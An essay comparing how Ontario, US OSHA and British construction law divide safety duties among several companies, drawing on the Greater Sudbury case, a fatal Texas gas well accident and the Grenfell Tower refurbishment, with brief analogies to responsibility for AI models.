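Ontario's Occupational Health and Safety Act defines the roles on a building project in advance. The owner commissions the work. The "constructor", usually a general contractor, undertakes the whole project and must make sure that every employer on it obeys the rules. An employer, defined as anyone who employs workers or contracts for their services, must ensure that the safety measures set out in regulations "are carried out in the workplace". The Act allows an owner to send people to check the quality of the work without becoming the constructor.

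In February 2015, Greater Sudbury hired a company called Interpaving to repair a water main downtown and repave the streets. The contract made Interpaving the constructor, with control of the whole project and responsibility for its safety. The city's inspectors visited to check that the work met the contract before the city paid for it. In September an Interpaving employee reversed a road grader through an intersection and killed a pedestrian. The regulations required a fence between the work and the street, and a signaller to guide the driver. Interpaving had provided neither, and a court convicted it.

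Ontario's labour ministry prosecuted the city as well. The trial judge acquitted it, finding that it was not an employer at the site because it had no control over the workers or the intersection, and that even if it was, it had taken every reasonable precaution. In 2021 the Ontario Court of Appeal rejected the first finding, holding that the city was an employer because its inspectors worked at the site. It sent the question of precautions back to a lower court.

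The city appealed to the Supreme Court of Canada. Nine judges heard the case, but one resigned before the decision, and the other eight split four to four. An appeal is dismissed when the judges tie, as the magazine OHS Canada explains, so the Court of Appeal's ruling stood. The court refused the city's request for a rehearing, according to MLT Aikins' *Supreme Court Of Canada Denies Rehearing In R v Greater Sudbury* (2024).

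### Control as part of the defence

In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Greater Sudbury (City)* (2023), Justice Martin wrote for the four judges who would have dismissed the appeal. She held that control is irrelevant to whether a company has an employer's duty or has breached it. The Act's definition of an employer does not mention control, and the legislature had deliberately widened it to cover companies that hire independent contractors, whom they typically do not control. In her view, the city was an employer both because it employed the inspectors and because it had contracted for Interpaving's services. The ministry only had to prove that the fence and the signaller were missing.

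The city could then avoid conviction by proving that it had taken every precaution reasonable in the circumstances, a defence known as due diligence. Martin would consider control only at this stage. She listed four things that a court might weigh:

- how much control the company had over the workplace and the workers
- whether it delegated control because it lacked the skill to carry out the project safely itself
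- whether it checked, before signing the contract, that the constructor was able to follow the regulations
- whether it monitored and supervised the constructor's work effectively

Ontario's courts call the Act a "belt and braces" scheme because it gives several companies the same responsibility, so that if one fails to protect a worker, another may succeed. Martin thought that companies would defeat this scheme if the ministry had to prove control. Several companies on a site often have some control over a hazard, and each could argue that another had more. A company also knows better than a prosecutor what it could have done, so it is fair to make the company produce the evidence.

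The defence does not always succeed. Martin cited an earlier case in which an excavation subcontractor relied on a general contractor's mistaken account of where a hazard was. The court found that reliance unreasonable and rejected the defence.

### Control as a condition of the duty

Justices Rowe and O'Bonsawin, with one other judge, would have considered control earlier. They accepted that the city employed its inspectors, but not that it employed Interpaving or Interpaving's workers. Where a regulation does not state whom it binds, they would apply it to an employer only if it relates to work that the employer controls and performs through its own workers or contractors. For example, a company hired to build a roof would have to make sure there was a barrier near the edge, but a company painting the walls inside would not.

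The three judges objected to Martin's approach with the example of a caterer that serves food on a large construction site. If another company puts up a crane nearby without the required safety switches, the ministry could charge the caterer, which would then have to prove that it could have done nothing about the crane. Martin replied that the duty covers only an employer's own workplace, which for a caterer would probably not be the whole site. But the crane is close to where the caterer works, so her reply does not fully answer the objection.

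Rowe and O'Bonsawin also doubted that widening the duty makes anyone safer. They called companies with no connection to a hazard "illusory braces" because such companies cannot remove it. When many parties are responsible, each may also assume that another has acted. A homeowner or small firm facing a fine of up to $500,000 and a year in prison might plead guilty to avoid the expense of proving its diligence.

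Their test answers part of Martin's worry about companies blaming one another. The court would ask what work each company had taken on, not how much control each had, and several companies could owe the same duty. The test is also harder to escape than OSHA's. Fama had contracted to roof the townhouses, so the rules for that work would probably have bound it even if it had given up its right to send roofers home. But an owner that hires a constructor to do everything would usually have no duty to comply with rules about the construction work.

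Justice Côté, dissenting separately, would have restored the acquittal. She defended the outcome of *Nor Eng*, a 2008 Ontario case about a bridge structure in Sudbury that collapsed during construction. An engineering company in Ottawa had produced two drawings for it months earlier and heard nothing more. The engineers in charge of the site filed the drawings without reviewing them, and the final design was very different. The trial judge held that the Ottawa company was not an employer at the site. Côté agreed, and could not see how the company could have proved due diligence over a structure it had no further part in. Martin would reply to such a case that distance from the site is itself evidence for the due diligence defence. The Ottawa company would probably have won under either approach, but under Martin's it might have had to go through a trial first.

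### Why the city won

In 2024 the Ontario Superior Court took up the question that the higher courts had sent back, whether the city had exercised due diligence. It agreed with the trial judge that the city had, and upheld the acquittal, according to Levy, Jakibchuk and Barbalat's *Ontario, Canada Court Affirms City Lacked Control of Workplace*. The court went through Martin's four factors. The city lacked a constructor's expertise, so it was reasonable to delegate the job. The city knew Interpaving well, having worked with it on more than 40 projects, according to Gowling WLG's *The risk equation in construction*. It had also held progress meetings and dealt with complaints from the public.

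The court also found that the city had no control over the workplace or the workers, even though it had a trailer on the site and carried out inspections there. The city had also hired and paid for police officers, but Interpaving directed them, according to HR Insider's *R v Greater Sudbury (City) Continued* (2024). McCarthy Tétrault's *Due Diligence Delivered* reports that the Court of Appeal refused on 31 March 2025 to hear a further appeal by the ministry, which ended the case nine and a half years after the accident.

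The strongest evidence for the city was an incident two weeks before the death. One of its inspectors saw Interpaving using an excavator in an intersection that was open to pedestrians and traffic, without the police officers that the contract required. He told an Interpaving supervisor, who did nothing. The inspector then went to the city's chief inspector, who contacted an Interpaving manager, and the manager stopped the work. The inspector also instructed that no work take place at such an intersection until police were present. On the day of the accident, Interpaving was again working through an open intersection and had not asked for police.

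Unlike Fama, the city had sent people to the site, noticed a danger and pressed the contractor until the work stopped. It is debatable whether that was enough. OSHA's directive expects a controlling employer to escalate when a contractor keeps breaking the rules, and Interpaving broke the same rule again within a fortnight. A company with full authority over the site might have needed to post someone at the intersection. The Ontario courts required less of the city because it had handed that authority to Interpaving, so giving up control helped the city, but only as part of its defence.

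### Which rule encourages companies to give up control?

To cite a controlling employer, OSHA must prove that the employer had authority and failed to take reasonable care. Under Martin's reading of Ontario law, the ministry has to prove neither. The table compares the two approaches when a contractor has broken a safety rule and endangered its own workers, and the other company is a private business with none of its own workers in danger.

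| What the other company did | US policy | Martin's reading of Ontario law |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the power to stop unsafe work and inspected regularly | Has a duty and has probably met it | In breach, but has a good defence |
| Kept the power and never inspected, like Fama | In breach | In breach, with almost no defence |
| Gave a contractor the power but still inspected, like Sudbury | Probably has no duty | In breach, but has a good defence |
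| Gave a contractor the power and never inspected | Probably has no duty | In breach, and must rely on its choice of contractor and its lack of control |

The approaches differ most in the last row. Under the US policy, a company that has genuinely given up its authority has no legal reason to check on the contractor. Under Martin's reading it does, because it may later need evidence of its diligence. Neither approach protects a company that keeps its authority but doesn't use it.

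Fama's case shows how the US rule could discourage good practice. Much of the evidence of Fama's control came from measures that safety inspectors would want a company to take, such as holding safety training, banning phones on roofs and sending home a man without a harness. A roofing company that had done none of this, and had kept no right to intervene, would have been harder to cite as a controlling employer.

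That incentive has limits. A clause giving up authority will not help a company that continues to direct the work. Most contractors also want the power to replace a bad crew for commercial reasons, and a contractor that keeps that power will find it hard to claim it has no influence over safety. A firm that uses the same workers for years may turn out to be their employer, as the administrative judge found in Fama's first case. The incentive is stronger where a company can give up control completely and still get what it wants, as a model developer may when it releases open weights.

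Ontario's approach has an incentive problem of its own, because the first and last of Martin's factors conflict. An owner does better if it had little control, but also if it supervised the contractor effectively. Roofing Canada's *Increased Liability of Owners Under the OHSA* (2023) complained that the judges had not explained when supervision becomes control, which left everyone from large developers to people renovating their homes unsure what to do. The 2024 ruling partly answers this. An owner can inspect the work, report dangers and insist on the terms of the contract without taking control, provided the contractor still directs the workers. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *R. v. Greater Sudbury (City)*, the court also counted in the city's favour that it had not used its contractual rights in a way that amounted to control. That might lead a cautious owner to leave some of its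 powers unused.

Côté's more basic fear was that owners would stop sending inspectors. If the city's inspectors had stayed away, nobody from the city would have seen the excavator among the pedestrians. Martin answered that sending inspectors did not create the city's duty, since hiring Interpaving had already made it an employer, and that inspections could only help its defence. That answer works on her reading of the Act, but the Court of Appeal, whose ruling stood after the tie, had relied on the inspectors alone and had not decided whether hiring a constructor also makes an owner an employer. So an owner that sends nobody to the site can still argue that it has no employer's duty there, and four of the eight Supreme Court judges would have agreed.

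## A gas well accident involving four companies

TCP Specialists, a Louisiana company with 17 employees, never had control over the equipment that injured one of its workers at a Texas gas well in December 2022. It did not supply the pipe that burst or open the valve that made it burst. Fama, by contrast, kept control over its roofing crews, and Greater Sudbury handed its control to a contractor. OSHA penalised TCP anyway, because it could have kept its workers further away. An administrative judge upheld the penalty in 2025, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, did the same on 12 June 2026 in Judge Henderson's opinion in *TCP Specialists, LLC v. Secretary of Labor* (2026).

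### Who did what at the well

C6 Operating ran the site. The well's production had dropped that October, and C6 hired contractors for a workover, which is maintenance meant to restore a well's output. Jaguar Energy Services operated the frac stack, an assembly of valves that controls the well's flow and pressure. Reliance Well Services ran a pump tank that drew pressure off the well through a pipe. TCP did the wireline work, lowering tools into the well on a cable.

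Henderson's account names only these four companies, but Gatto, the administrative judge, writes in *Secretary of Labor v. TCP Specialists, LLC* that four more had a part in the job. One of them, Brammer Engineering, supplied the site supervisor, who directed the whole workover, so the person in charge of C6's site came from another firm.

Until the morning of 5 December, a Jaguar pipe connected the frac stack to the pump tank, with restraints to stop it whipping about if it burst. Someone then removed it, for reasons the trial never established, and Jaguar borrowed a pipe from Reliance. The borrowed pipe was corroded, which neither company knew. The Reliance employee who lent it had not inspected it and was unsure whether anyone else had. Nobody pressure-tested it or restrained it with the chains Reliance had on site, and nobody told TCP's crew about it.

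TCP's crew of three finished its first job in about two hours. Before the second job, the crew's supervisor, Jason Walker, noticed that the pressure in the well had risen. He told people from the other companies, and the group agreed to release the pressure during that job. Hours later, Walker realised that nobody had released it and that it had nearly doubled. He sent one of his crew, Tristan McLelland, to tell the site supervisor.

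A small group gathered at the wellhead. The site supervisor told the Reliance employee to close the pipe at the pump tank end, so that he could read the pressure on a gauge there, and then told a Jaguar employee to open a valve on the frac stack. By Henderson's account, the Jaguar employee broke protocol by opening the valve without making sure that another was fully shut. The release should have been slow, but it came all at once. Within seconds the pipe burst and whipped around, throwing one worker nearly 60 feet. The accident killed the site supervisor and a Jaguar employee and put three other people in hospital, one of them from TCP.

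Three of the companies created this hazard together. Reliance lent a bad pipe, Jaguar fitted it and opened the valve, and Brammer's supervisor gave the order. The fourth company, TCP, had twice pointed out the rising pressure, and McLelland went to the wellhead because of its second warning, shortly before the pipe burst.

### Distance as part of the hazard

OSHA cited TCP under the General Duty Clause, which applies where no specific standard covers a hazard. Under OSHRC's earlier decisions, OSHA's description of the hazard in such a case must refer to the physical things that could injure people, not just to a missing precaution. It must also include conditions or practices that the employer could reasonably be expected to control.

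TCP argued that the hazard was a corroded pipe under pressure, which Reliance had supplied and Jaguar had pressurised. Gatto agreed that TCP controlled neither the pipe nor the valves. But he defined the hazard as TCP's employees standing close to the frac stack and the piping while the other contractors released the pressure. He reasoned that the Act concerns the conditions in which an employer puts its workers, so the immediate cause of one accident does not define the hazard. For example, a badly fitted joint on a sound pipe might have hurt the same people in the same place.

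Henderson accepted the definition because releasing the pressure endangered only people nearby, which made their closeness to the well a necessary part of the hazard. TCP had not disputed that it controlled where its employees stood. On this reasoning, a hazard has a source and an exposure, and one company may control the exposure while others control the source.

Because of this definition, OSHA also did not need to prove that TCP knew about the corrosion. Walker testified that he knew pipes could explode and whip around during such an operation, and that people could protect themselves by not standing right beside them. The law treats a supervisor's knowledge as the company's.

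TCP objected that "standing too close" was just another way of saying "no buffer zone", the precaution OSHA wanted. Henderson answered that the frac stack and the piping were physical objects, so OSHA had not described the hazard as a missing precaution. Gatto conceded that the hazard and the precaution overlapped, but relied on a 2018 OSHRC decision that allows some overlap.

TCP had a point, because once a worker's position counts as part of a hazard, the worker's own employer can control some part of nearly every hazard on a site, so the control requirement excludes very little. The main limit on the duty is the rule that OSHA must identify a feasible precaution that would have materially reduced the danger.

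TCP also complained that pressurised equipment is everywhere in the oil and gas industry, so a company could not tell when it was breaking the law. Henderson replied that the citation concerned only the release of pressure, not all work near such equipment.

### Which precautions could TCP take?

OSHA proposed that TCP should have restrained the pipe or set up a buffer zone, an area workers must stay out of. An American Petroleum Institute guide recommends one or the other.

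Gatto rejected line restraints as a feasible precaution for TCP. They were practical in general, and TCP's employees had seen them on about half of their earlier jobs. OSHA argued that a precaution could count as feasible even if it involved another employer's equipment. Gatto declined to read the law so broadly, because a company must be able to carry out its duty. He reasoned that "[a]sking for line restraints is different from using line restraints", and TCP could only suggest using them because Reliance owned and controlled them.

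TCP then argued that the other contractors had better ways to prevent the accident, such as testing the pipe and opening the valves in the right order. Gatto held that this did not excuse TCP, because it still had a duty to its own employees and could have kept them back without touching anyone else's equipment.

| Precaution | Who had the power to take it | What TCP could do |
|---|---|---|
| Test the pipe before using it | Reliance or Jaguar | Ask whether anyone had tested it |
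| Restrain the pipe | Reliance, which owned the chains | Ask for restraints |
| Release the pressure in a safe sequence | Jaguar, on the site supervisor's orders | Report the rising pressure, and stop work if it saw danger |
| Keep TCP's workers away from the wellhead | TCP | Order them back |

The evidence for the buffer zone came mainly from OSHA's expert, Paul Luker, a safety consultant with about 35 years' experience in the industry. He testified that companies routinely keep people 100 feet away during comparable work unless they have to be closer to do the job. They use a round number because crews would struggle to calculate an exact distance in the field. Luker had made no calculations himself, and the passage of the industry guide that OSHA relied on gives no distance. Investigators found fragments of pipe more than 100 feet away.

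However, the accident had injured nobody outside that distance, and TCP's own expert, Jarold Elgin, agreed that a 100-foot zone would have reduced the risk. Elgin had seen such zones only during pipe testing, and did not think TCP should have set one up. Gatto sided with Luker because a precaution only has to reduce a danger materially, not remove it.

One accident and a rule of thumb are modest evidence for a figure of exactly 100 feet. The appeals court only had to decide whether a reasonable judge could have accepted the figure, not whether it was right. Henderson added in a footnote that the decision does not require a 100-foot zone every time a company depressurises a well.

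TCP also claimed that its two workers had to be near the wellhead to monitor the pressure and make sure nobody closed a valve on its cable. According to Luker, the job then needed only the Reliance employee, who was to read a gauge from behind a protective plate, and the Jaguar employee operating the valve. He saw no reason for anyone to be inside the buffer zone while the pipe came under pressure. McLelland could have delivered his message almost anywhere on the site, and his colleague Brian Walker did not yet need to watch the pressure. This was probably the most important finding against TCP, because a buffer zone would not have excluded its workers if they had been doing something essential at the wellhead.

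### No procedures and few questions

When an employer already has safety procedures for a hazard, OSHA has to show that those procedures are inadequate. TCP had none for this hazard. Its employees described an informal rule about staying away from pressurised equipment, but could not explain how far away to stay, or when. That morning they had talked with some of the other contractors about the position of the equipment, the well pressure and the danger of overhead loads, but not about buffer zones or restraints. Gatto noted that a safety rule doesn't have to be in writing, but that the employer must communicate it clearly.

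TCP's remaining defence was that it had reasonably relied on specialists. OSHRC accepted such a defence in *Sasser Electric* (1984), where a company had hired a crane operator several times without an accident, and only the operator could keep the crane clear of power lines. Similarly, the general contractor in OSHA's directive does not have to test the outlets of an electrical firm it knows to be competent.

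Gatto rejected the defence for two reasons. First, the defence is available only to an employer that did not actually know of the danger, and Walker knew that his workers were near the wellhead and that the others were about to release the pressure. Second, TCP's reliance was unreasonable. It had never worked with the site supervisor or with Jaguar's crew. When Walker asked for the written procedures for the well, the supervisor said he had no copy. Nobody held a formal safety meeting to analyse the job's risks. Despite these warning signs, TCP did not ask whether anyone had tested the pipe or would restrain it.

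Gatto did not fault TCP for failing to use restraints it did not own, but he did count its failure to ask about them against it. That failure weakened the claim that TCP had sensibly trusted the other companies, and he mentioned it again when assessing how serious the violation was. A company that can only ask about a safeguard still has a reason to do so, because the answer, or the lack of one, may be grounds for moving its workers.

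### The penalties

Gatto set TCP's penalty at the $6,250 OSHA had proposed, which included a 60% reduction for the company's small size. Neither his decision nor Henderson's reports whether OSHA cited anyone else. *OSHA Violations in SAN AUGUSTINE, Texas*, an unofficial listing of Labor Department data, lists penalties of $10,938 each for Reliance and Brammer and $6,250 for Jaguar. It lists none for the crane company or for Eastern Energy Services, which had provided equipment that sealed the top of the well around TCP's cable.

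The listing gives no dates or grounds for these inspections and does not mention the accident. But the company names match those in Gatto's decision, and the inspection numbers are close together, so the penalties very probably relate to the accident. Jaguar seems to have had its penalty reduced, because *Jeremy Martin, Hershel Sullivan Killed in Work Accident in San Augustine, TX*, a post on an injury-law website, says that OSHA had recommended just under $11,000 for a single alleged violation. The ten recent inspections in the listing do not include one of C6, which operated the well, so it is unclear whether OSHA ever cited that company.

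OSHA apparently started from one figure and adjusted it for the size of each company, so these amounts are not shares of the blame. TCP's penalty would have been $15,625 before the reduction for size, and a 30% reduction from the same sum gives the $10,938 that Reliance and Brammer faced.

### Answering for exposure alone

Rath and Idzik (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Ruled on Exposing Employer Defenses in Multi-Employer Worksite Case*, treat TCP as an exposing employer under OSHA's multi-employer policy. They advise contractors to identify the dangerous phases of a job before it begins and to move their employees away from hazards they don't need to be near. But Henderson did not rely on the policy. The General Duty Clause itself requires an employer to protect its own employees, so TCP would have had the same duty even if a court had struck the policy down.

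This duty is easier to defend than a controlling employer's, but it protects fewer people. TCP's buffer zone would have applied only to TCP's workers, and both people who died worked for other companies, as Bloomberg Law's *Oil and Gas Contractor Loses Worker Safety Appeal at DC Circuit* (2026) notes. If every company had kept its own people back, fewer would have been near the pipe when it burst, but only the companies that controlled the pipe and valves could have prevented the burst.

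A company that cannot control the source of a hazard must therefore still be responsible for the exposure it can change, while the companies that control the source keep their own duties. A hospital cannot repair the language model that drafts its letters, but it can decide which letters the model drafts and whether staff check them before they reach a patient.

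## British construction law and the Grenfell Tower fire

British construction law tries to settle each company's safety duties before work begins. At the Texas gas well, where nobody tested the borrowed pipe, OSHA worked out which company should have done what only after two people had died. *The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015* (2015), which have applied in England, Scotland and Wales since 6 April 2015, place duties on the client, the designers, the principal designer, the principal contractor and the other contractors. A company's duties depend on the function it performs. It can perform several functions if it has the skills for them, according to *Summary of duties under Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015 (CDM 2015)*, published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace safety regulator.

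The fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, is a hard test of this approach. The tower's refurbishment between 2012 and 2016 involved a client, an architect, a principal contractor, a specialist cladding firm, a fire engineer and a safety coordinator, who together covered the building in combustible panels. In June 2017 the fire spread up the outside of the tower, and 72 people died.

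### What each party must do

The client, meaning whoever commissions the project, must allow enough time and resources for people to do the work without risk to anyone's health or safety, so far as is reasonably practicable. Applying that limit, which recurs throughout the Regulations, means weighing a risk against the difficulty and cost of reducing it. If more than one contractor is likely to work on the project, the client must also appoint two coordinators in writing before construction starts: a principal designer, who must be a designer "with control over the pre-construction phase", and a principal contractor, who takes charge of safety during the building work.

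A business client that does not appoint a coordinator must carry out the coordinator's duties itself. If a homeowner does not appoint one, the role goes to the designer or contractor who is actually in control of that phase of the work.

A designer is anyone who prepares or modifies a design in the course of business, or has someone under their control do so. "Design" includes specifications as well as drawings, so a contractor that replaces one insulation board with another, or a client that insists on a particular material, has probably become a designer. Designers must eliminate foreseeable risks so far as is reasonably practicable. They must reduce or control any risks that remain and tell the principal designer about them. OSHA's directive does not require this of an architect who has no authority over the site.

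The duty also covers designs that foreign firms draw up for British buildings. The British company that commissioned the design must make sure it meets the same requirements. If no British company commissioned it, the client must do so.

The principal designer plans, manages and monitors the project before construction starts, and must make sure all the designers carry out their duties. The principal contractor does the equivalent job during construction. It also organises cooperation between contractors, including those who work on the site one after another, and keeps unauthorised people out. Every contractor remains responsible for its own work and, under the 2015 Regulations, must also follow directions from the principal designer or the principal contractor.

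This last rule reverses the logic of the US policy, under which a company's duty follows from authority it already has. A British coordinator's appointment gives it both the duty and some of the authority, so it cannot easily argue that its contract gave it no power to act.

Some duties apply to everybody. Designers and contractors must not accept a job for which they lack the skills, knowledge and experience, and whoever appoints them must take reasonable steps to check that they have these. Companies must cooperate with others on the same site or a neighbouring one, as far as those others need to fulfil their own duties. Anyone who works under another's control must report anything they know of that is likely to endanger people.

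### Three documents

The Regulations also prescribe what information must pass between these parties.

| Document | Who prepares it | Who uses it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-construction information | The client, with the principal designer's help | Every designer and contractor, including those bidding for the job | The hazards of the site and the design, and plans for dealing with them |
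| Construction phase plan | The principal contractor, before setting up the site | The contractors, who must follow the parts relevant to their work | Site rules and safety arrangements |
| Health and safety file | The principal designer, with information from the designers and the principal contractor | The client, and later any buyer of the building | What people working on the building in future will need to know |

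The client must supply information that it has or could reasonably obtain. The US standard for confined spaces is less demanding, requiring a property owner to share only what it knows. The health and safety file is kept after the companies' involvement ends. A client that sells the building must give the file to the buyer and make sure the buyer understands its purpose.

### The evidence for involving designers

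A designer can sometimes cheaply remove a danger that a site manager can only control. If an architect draws a parapet wall 42 inches high around a flat roof, it will act as a guardrail for everyone who later works there. With a lower wall, every contractor on the roof has to provide other protection, and one of them may fail to do so.

The Regulations implement an EU directive, 92/57/EEC. Its preamble says that poor design, organisation or planning before work starts played a part in more than half of the accidents on European construction sites. A review for the European Foundation for the Improvement of Living and Working Conditions, an EU research body, traced about 60% of construction deaths to decisions made before work began on site, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Enhancing Safety Before Breaking Ground* (2008). That figure includes deaths linked to failures in organising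 the work, so it overstates how many better design alone could have prevented.

In the United States, Michael Behm looked for the same connection in accident records. *Establishing the Link between Construction Fatalities and Disabling Injuries* (Behm, 2004) recommended that regulators, insurers and the construction industry adopt design for safety as one of several measures. His 2005 review of 224 deaths linked 42% of them to design.

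These percentages depend on judgements made after the event, when it is easier to think of a design that would have helped. Linking a death to the design does not mean that the designer caused it or should have foreseen it. Behm did not claim that his cases were a statistically accurate sample of American accidents.

The studies also cannot show whether a legal duty changes what designers do, because they did not compare places with and without one. The 2015 Regulations require the government to publish a review at least every five years, with the first due by April 2020. Each review must assess how far the rules achieve their objectives and whether lighter regulation would achieve them too. Measuring the rules' effect on injuries would be difficult, since Britain has had a version of them since 1995 and building methods have changed a great deal since then. The case for designers' duties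 therefore rests on good reasons to think that designers could prevent accidents, and evidence that the duties have made them do so is harder to find.

### Which rules applied to Grenfell Tower

The Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea owned the tower and paid for the refurbishment. A separate body, the Kensington and Chelsea Tenant Management Organisation (TMO), managed the building and acted as client. The TMO hired the architects Studio E in 2012 and the contractor Rydon in 2014, and Rydon subcontracted the cladding to Harley. *The refurbishment of Grenfell Tower* (2024), the fourth volume of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, gives the fullest account of what they did.

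These companies chose the cladding in 2013 and 2014, under the 2007 version of the construction regulations, which did not require a principal designer. A "CDM co-ordinator" advised the client and was supposed to make sure the designers coordinated health and safety. The consultancy Artelia held that post, according to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024). The 2015 Regulations replaced the 2007 version partway through the building work, with a transition period that ended on 6 October 2015.

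The fire safety of the new wall fell mainly under different legislation, the Building Regulations 2010, which required external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire". Under official guidance, the insulation in those walls should be of limited combustibility if the building had a storey 18 metres or more above the ground. The borough council's building control department had to check the plans and the work.

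The 2015 Regulations probably would not have required anyone to protect the residents from the finished cladding. A designer's duty under them covers people whom the construction work may affect, people who maintain or clean the structure, and people who use a structure "designed as a workplace". Residents were in the first group during the work, but they were not in the third group afterwards because a block of flats is not designed as a workplace. HSE's summary describes the duty more broadly, as covering a building's maintenance and use once it is built. The refurbishment is still a fair test of the idea behind the Regulations that people are safer when each function has a named holder.

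### Who thought that someone else had checked

The panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily, between two thin sheets of aluminium. The Inquiry found that they were the main cause of the fire's rapid spread. Combustible insulation boards behind the panels made the fire worse. Every company in the table had some responsibility for whether these materials were suitable.

| Company | Its job | What it assumed |
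|---|---|---|
| Studio E, the architect | Lead designer, obliged by contract to seek to ensure that all designs complied with the law | Specialists would answer for their own designs, and building control would confirm that they complied |
| Harley, the cladding subcontractor | Detailed design of the cladding | Studio E had checked that the original drawings and specification complied |
| Rydon, the principal contractor | All design and construction, including compliance with the Building Regulations | Others had established that the design was safe before Rydon arrived, and building control would find any defects |
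| Building control | Checking plans and inspecting work on the public's behalf | The professionals had satisfied themselves that the materials were suitable |

Studio E and Harley relied on each other, and Studio E and Rydon both relied on a council surveyor who was relying on them. Each could point to another firm that seemed competent, and the number of firms involved made everyone more confident.

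The Inquiry found that the manufacturers had deliberately misled the market about how their products behaved in a fire, which makes the other companies' mistakes easier to understand. But some of the documents those companies received contained warnings.

The panels had a certificate from an independent body, and its first page gave the impression that they met the guidance on how flames spread across a surface. Later sections showed that the certificate covered panels of a different colour and finish from Grenfell's, and that a fire-retardant version existed. Bruce Sounes, who led the project at Studio E, received the certificate in April 2014 and did not read all of it carefully. Neil Crawford, who took over the daily work that summer, thought it unlikely he had looked at it. The council's surveyor, John Hoban, told the hearing he had probably read only the first page, but the Inquiry did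 not believe he had looked at it at all.

The insulation posed a similar problem. Its manufacturer, Celotex, advertised it as having passed a large fire test and as suitable for tall buildings. However, the test result applied only to the combination of panels and insulation in the tested wall, and the wall at Grenfell Tower was different. Nobody made the necessary comparison between the two walls. Similarly, if another company has changed an AI model since its developer tested it, someone needs to compare the changed model with the one tested.

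Staff at Studio E also made assumptions about each other's work. Junior staff wrote most of the specification, which named the insulation and listed the aluminium panels as an alternative to zinc. Sounes trusted them to complete it. Crawford and one of the junior architects assumed that Sounes had checked the materials, but he hadn't, and he didn't tell Crawford this when he handed over the project. Harley later substituted another Celotex product for the one in the specification. Crawford received its data sheet and trusted that Harley knew the product was suitable.

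### The missing fire advice

The TMO had hired a fire engineering firm, Exova, whose advice might have broken this circle. Exova produced three versions of an outline fire strategy. In the third, which did not mention the cladding, Exova gave a provisional opinion that the refurbishment would not make fire more likely to spread over the outside walls. It promised an analysis in a later version, which it never produced.

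Several people had reason to notice that the strategy was incomplete. Sounes thought the contractor was responsible for getting the advice completed, but did not warn Rydon that part of it was missing. The minutes of a meeting held two weeks after Rydon's appointment wrongly recorded the strategy as complete. Rydon's contracts manager, Simon Lawrence, read the third version at least twice without noticing that no fourth version had been issued. He said at several meetings that he would contact Exova, but never did. Rydon then decided not to appoint a fire engineer, and the Inquiry found no sign that it had told anyone.

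In September 2014 Harley asked where to put the cavity barriers, which stop fire from travelling through the gap behind the panels. Studio E should have settled this well before then. Crawford forwarded the question to Exova and passed messages back and forth without forming a view. Exova gave its advice based on incomplete information. Harley's drawings had no cavity barriers around the windows. Crawford approved the drawings because, in his view, Studio E had to check only that they matched the "architectural intent" of the original design.

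All these companies exchanged information in that episode, much as the 2015 Regulations would have required, but they did not establish who had to make the decision.

### The last check

Studio E applied for building control approval in August 2014, after some demolition and site clearance had begun. The drawings arrived nearly two months later, and some showed zinc panels although the designers had by then chosen the aluminium ones. None specified the type of panel or insulation to be used. Hoban told the hearing that he approved the plans on condition that the wall followed the official guidance, but no record of the conditions survives, and the formal notice seems never to have been sent. The Inquiry concluded that he should have rejected the application.

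Hoban had been with the department for more than 25 years, but this was the first time he had dealt with new cladding on a residential tower. He was overworked and had come in at weekends to keep up. He did not visit the site between 15 May and 17 August 2015, while cladding was going up, partly because he trusted the professionals working there. In July 2016 he arranged for a certificate stating that the work complied.

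His manager, John Allen, told the hearing that there was little point in rejecting an incomplete application because the builders could carry on anyway. The Inquiry found this view disturbing in a public official, but it is a reasonable description of a check that comes too late to stop the work.

### Was the division of duties at fault?

The Inquiry criticised Rydon for having no matrix of responsibilities, a table listing each decision and the company responsible for it. Without one, the companies designing the cladding did not realise that certain fire safety decisions were theirs. A matrix would probably have exposed the confusion over the cavity barriers, and perhaps the unfinished fire strategy.

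But the companies did have written duties. Rydon's contract made it responsible for all of the design, whoever did the work, and Studio E had agreed to seek to ensure that every design complied with the law. The architects understood their obligations differently. They worked for Rydon for nearly two years before the two firms signed a formal contract in February 2016, and Crawford said it was not unusual for a project to finish without one. A matrix might not solve this problem, since people who don't read their contracts might not read it either.

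Competence was at least as serious a problem. Studio E had no significant experience of recladding residential towers. Nobody on Rydon's team had any substantive knowledge of the Building Regulations, and a company that knows too little to recognise a wrong answer can do little to coordinate others' work. Rydon accepted that it had in substance provided only a management service. As principal contractor under the 2007 rules, it had to satisfy itself that the designers it engaged were competent, but it made no serious effort to do so.

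Grenfell also supports Justices Rowe and O'Bonsawin's warning in the Sudbury case that, when many parties are responsible for a hazard, each may assume that another has dealt with it. This does not mean that fewer companies should have had the duty. If the law had made Studio E alone responsible, the wall would have been just as dangerous, because Studio E did not check it. The overlap caused trouble because each firm treated the others' duties as a substitute for its own. A rule that makes several companies responsible for the same hazard therefore has to specify what each must check for itself, such as reading the whole certificate or comparing the tested wall with the real one.

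The witnesses' claims that they assumed others had checked call for some caution, since such claims are convenient after the fact. Morby reports in *Grenfell Tower firms accused of merry-go-round of buck passing* that the Inquiry's lead lawyer, Richard Millett, accused every firm critically involved of trying to shift the blame. His only exception was building control, which had admitted its failure. But emails and minutes from the time support much of the witnesses' account, including how the question about cavity barriers was passed back and forth.

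### The post that nobody would take

Grenfell directly tested only one part of the 2015 Regulations, the appointment of a principal designer. Because the project had begun under the old rules, the TMO had until 6 October 2015 to appoint one. According to Construction Management's *Grenfell*, a report on the hearings, the TMO's project manager, Claire Williams, first expected Artelia to take the post, but it declined. So did Rydon, Studio E and an outside consultancy, Bailey Garner, which thought the job should go to someone who had been involved from the start.

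Eight days before the deadline, Williams emailed Artelia to ask what to do if no natural candidate came forward, and added that she was "at a loss" (Williams, 2015, *Grenfell*). The TMO eventually took on the role itself. It would have had the duties anyway, because the transitional rules gave them to any client that missed the deadline.

Artelia had told Williams that the design was essentially complete, so she believed that little remained except to compile the health and safety file. She turned down Artelia's offer to stay on as a paid adviser. According to Building's *Grenfell client chose not to hire design adviser* (2020), the client also ruled out specialist design advice that would have cost about £30,000, although it appeared to be struggling with design questions. The client was trying to save £800,000 on a project worth about £9 million.

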